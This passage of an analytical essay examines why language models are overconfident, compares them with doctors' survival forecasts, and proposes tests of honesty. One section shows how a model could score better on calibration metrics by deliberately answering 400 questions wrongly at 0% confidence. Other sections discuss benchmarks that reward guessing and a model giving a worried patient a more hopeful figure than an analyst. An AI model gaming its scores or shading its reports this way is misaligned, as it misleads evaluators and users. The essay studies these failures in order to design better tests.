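Another reply is that nobody observes doctors' beliefs directly either. Lamont and Christakis treated what a doctor told a researcher as the doctor's belief, but that was also a statement, made to a listener with no personal stake in the news. Testers can likewise ask a model for its confidence in different settings and report any discrepancy without deciding whether the model has beliefs. This seems the better reply, because it also works for models whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

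### Where models' overconfidence comes from

Language models might be overconfident simply because they learn from text written by people, who are often overconfident. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, using newly generated yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. People answered 66% of them correctly with an average confidence of 70%, an overestimate of about 4 points. The five models, all now old, overestimated their accuracy by 20 points (o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5).

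GPT-4o's errors followed a different pattern from people's, which suggests that models did not simply copy human confidence. When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. For every 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points and GPT-4o's by about 25. GPT-4o's overconfidence therefore grew as its confidence fell, while people's had disappeared by the time they called a question a coin toss, when they were right 54% of the time.

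People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.082 between their average confidence in each question. Models' medical forecasts both overestimate and underestimate survival, whereas hospice doctors mostly overestimated it, which is another reason to doubt that models simply copy people.

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper better fits a second experiment, in which people saw a model's answer and could revise their own. Seeing the answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate but also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points with no significant further gain in accuracy, so users can pick up a model's overconfidence, whatever its source.

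Developers first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. If human text were the main source of overconfidence, the overconfidence should already be present after the first stage. Miao and Ungar report that the further-trained versions are more overconfident. On mathematics problems, average stated confidence was 88% for the further-trained Llama and Qwen models, compared with 45% and 66% for the original versions. It hardly differed between the two Mistral versions. These comparisons are rough because the averages may not cover the same questions. The paper also gives two different averages, 48.1% and 24.2%, for the original Llama on one set of trivia questions.

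Raters' preferences could explain such an increase. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that training on human ratings rewards confident replies whether or not they are right. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that later training contributes, but they tested only models that had already been through it. Neither paper measured what raters prefer. Even if raters do favour confident replies, models would not be inheriting human overconfidence in the usual sense, since people can be modest about their own knowledge and still like confident advice. Raters may be better compared to doctors' patients than to doctors. Lamont and Christakis cite studies in which cancer patients wanted detailed prognoses but also good news.

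### Scores that reward guessing and deliberate errors

A model might also give unreliable answers because its developers optimise it for tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses on those 400, gets 10% of them right and scores 640, despite giving 360 wrong answers.

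*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely used benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few separate tests for made-up answers will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want to change their scoring. They published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

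Changing the reward seems to change models' behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that made-up answers are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

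But this incentive explains guessing better than it explains overconfident percentages. If a benchmark counts only right answers, a model that guesses and states 10% confidence scores just as well as one that states 95%. The high percentages must have another cause, perhaps raters' preferences or the lack of any reward for accurate confidence.

Scoring the percentages lets a model earn a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving wrong answers at 0% confidence, the problem mentioned in the first section. The table shows what would happen if the model in the running example did this only for the 400 questions it would otherwise have answered at 70% confidence.

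| Measure | Real attempt at every question | Deliberate errors on 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 48% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.643 | 0.885 |
| Brier score | 0.2175 | 0.1095 |
| Scaled Brier score | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.483 | 0.371 |

Every measure of confidence improves, although the model has become much less useful. Only accuracy and the last row get worse. The model isn't misreporting anything, because 0% is the right confidence for a deliberate error.

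The last row is the average of the training reward described in the first section, *z* − (*c* − *z*)², which also rewards correctness. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states exactly that. The expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

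Adding a reward for correctness doesn't work with every scoring rule. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With one point added for a right answer, an honest answer with 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate error. Under this rule, a deliberate error scores better on average than an honest answer whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

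### Proposals for testing honesty

The following suggestions are proposals that combine methods from the studies above, not an established standard.

Testers should report both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the direction of the error, for example as average confidence minus accuracy. Because of the hard-easy effect, they should do this separately for easy and hard questions.

Testers should also ask a model for the same forecast in more than one format, such as a best guess, a range and a probability. If a bias appears in only one format, the format is a likely cause. The PiPS2 clinicians looked optimistic when they chose categories but not when they gave probabilities. Stockler and colleagues found that oncologists' worst-case estimates can be accurate too, as about 10% of patients died before the time that the oncologists expected 90% to outlive.

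To separate overoptimism from percentages that are too extreme, a test should pair events people want with events they don't. In this invented example, both kinds of event happen 75% of the time.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of wanted events | Stated chance of unwanted events |
|---|---|---|
| Too extreme | 90% | 90% |
| Overoptimistic | 90% | 60% |
| Overpessimistic | 60% | 90% |

If a test asked only about wanted events, forecasters whose probabilities are too extreme would look the same as forecasters who are overoptimistic. The tester can also ask about an event and its opposite in separate sessions. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of being alive in 60 days and a 50% chance of having died by then, the two add up to 120%, which suggests that the model tends to agree with whatever the question proposes, rather than that it is optimistic about the patient.

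To test for misreporting, a tester can adapt the Chicago survey. In one session, an analyst asks the model for the probability that a treatment will work. In another, a worried patient gives the same facts and asks the same question. The tester then counts how often the patient gets the same figure as the analyst, a more hopeful one, a less hopeful one or none. By repeating each request several times, the tester can also measure accidental variation, which Lamont and Christakis could discuss but not measure. Where possible, the tester should add evidence from the model's behaviour, such as which questions it skips when wrong answers lose points.

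The test should cover words as well as numbers, since many replies express confidence only in phrases such as "it is likely". Liu and Cohan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that models did not use such phrases for consistent levels of internal confidence across different kinds of task. A difference in wording between the replies to the analyst and the patient may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than an attempt to reassure.

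### Human experts as a benchmark

The last proposal is to have several human experts answer the same questions as the model. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* supports this kind of comparison in prognosis. It documents clinicians' errors but concludes that their predictions should remain the benchmark for any new method. The PiPS2 doctors were right for 94 of the 122 patients they predicted would die within a week (77%) and 226 of the 335 they predicted would die within three weeks (67%). A new method that does worse than this is of little use to a hospital that already employs doctors.

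A human benchmark also shows how well anyone can judge a given set of questions. In Sun and colleagues' test, people overestimated their accuracy by only 4 points, so large overconfidence on those questions was avoidable. A comparison with chance is less informative. The PiPS2 paper compares the clinicians' 62% accuracy across three survival categories with 33% for random choice, but someone who always chose the longest category would have been right for 45% of patients.

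ConfidenceBench's comparison with a single volunteer is weak because one expert may be unrepresentative. If experts' overconfidence typically varies by about 10 points from person to person, a single expert could easily be 10 points from the average, while the mean of ten experts would typically be only about 3 points away. PiPS2 also cites evidence that estimates agreed by several professionals are more accurate than those made by one.

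However, a larger panel only cancels errors that differ between its members. If the members all tend to be too optimistic, their average will be too. A model that matched the Chicago doctors' private estimates would have predicted a median survival nearly three times the actual one. Testers should therefore report how the model compares with the experts and, separately, how both compare with what happened.
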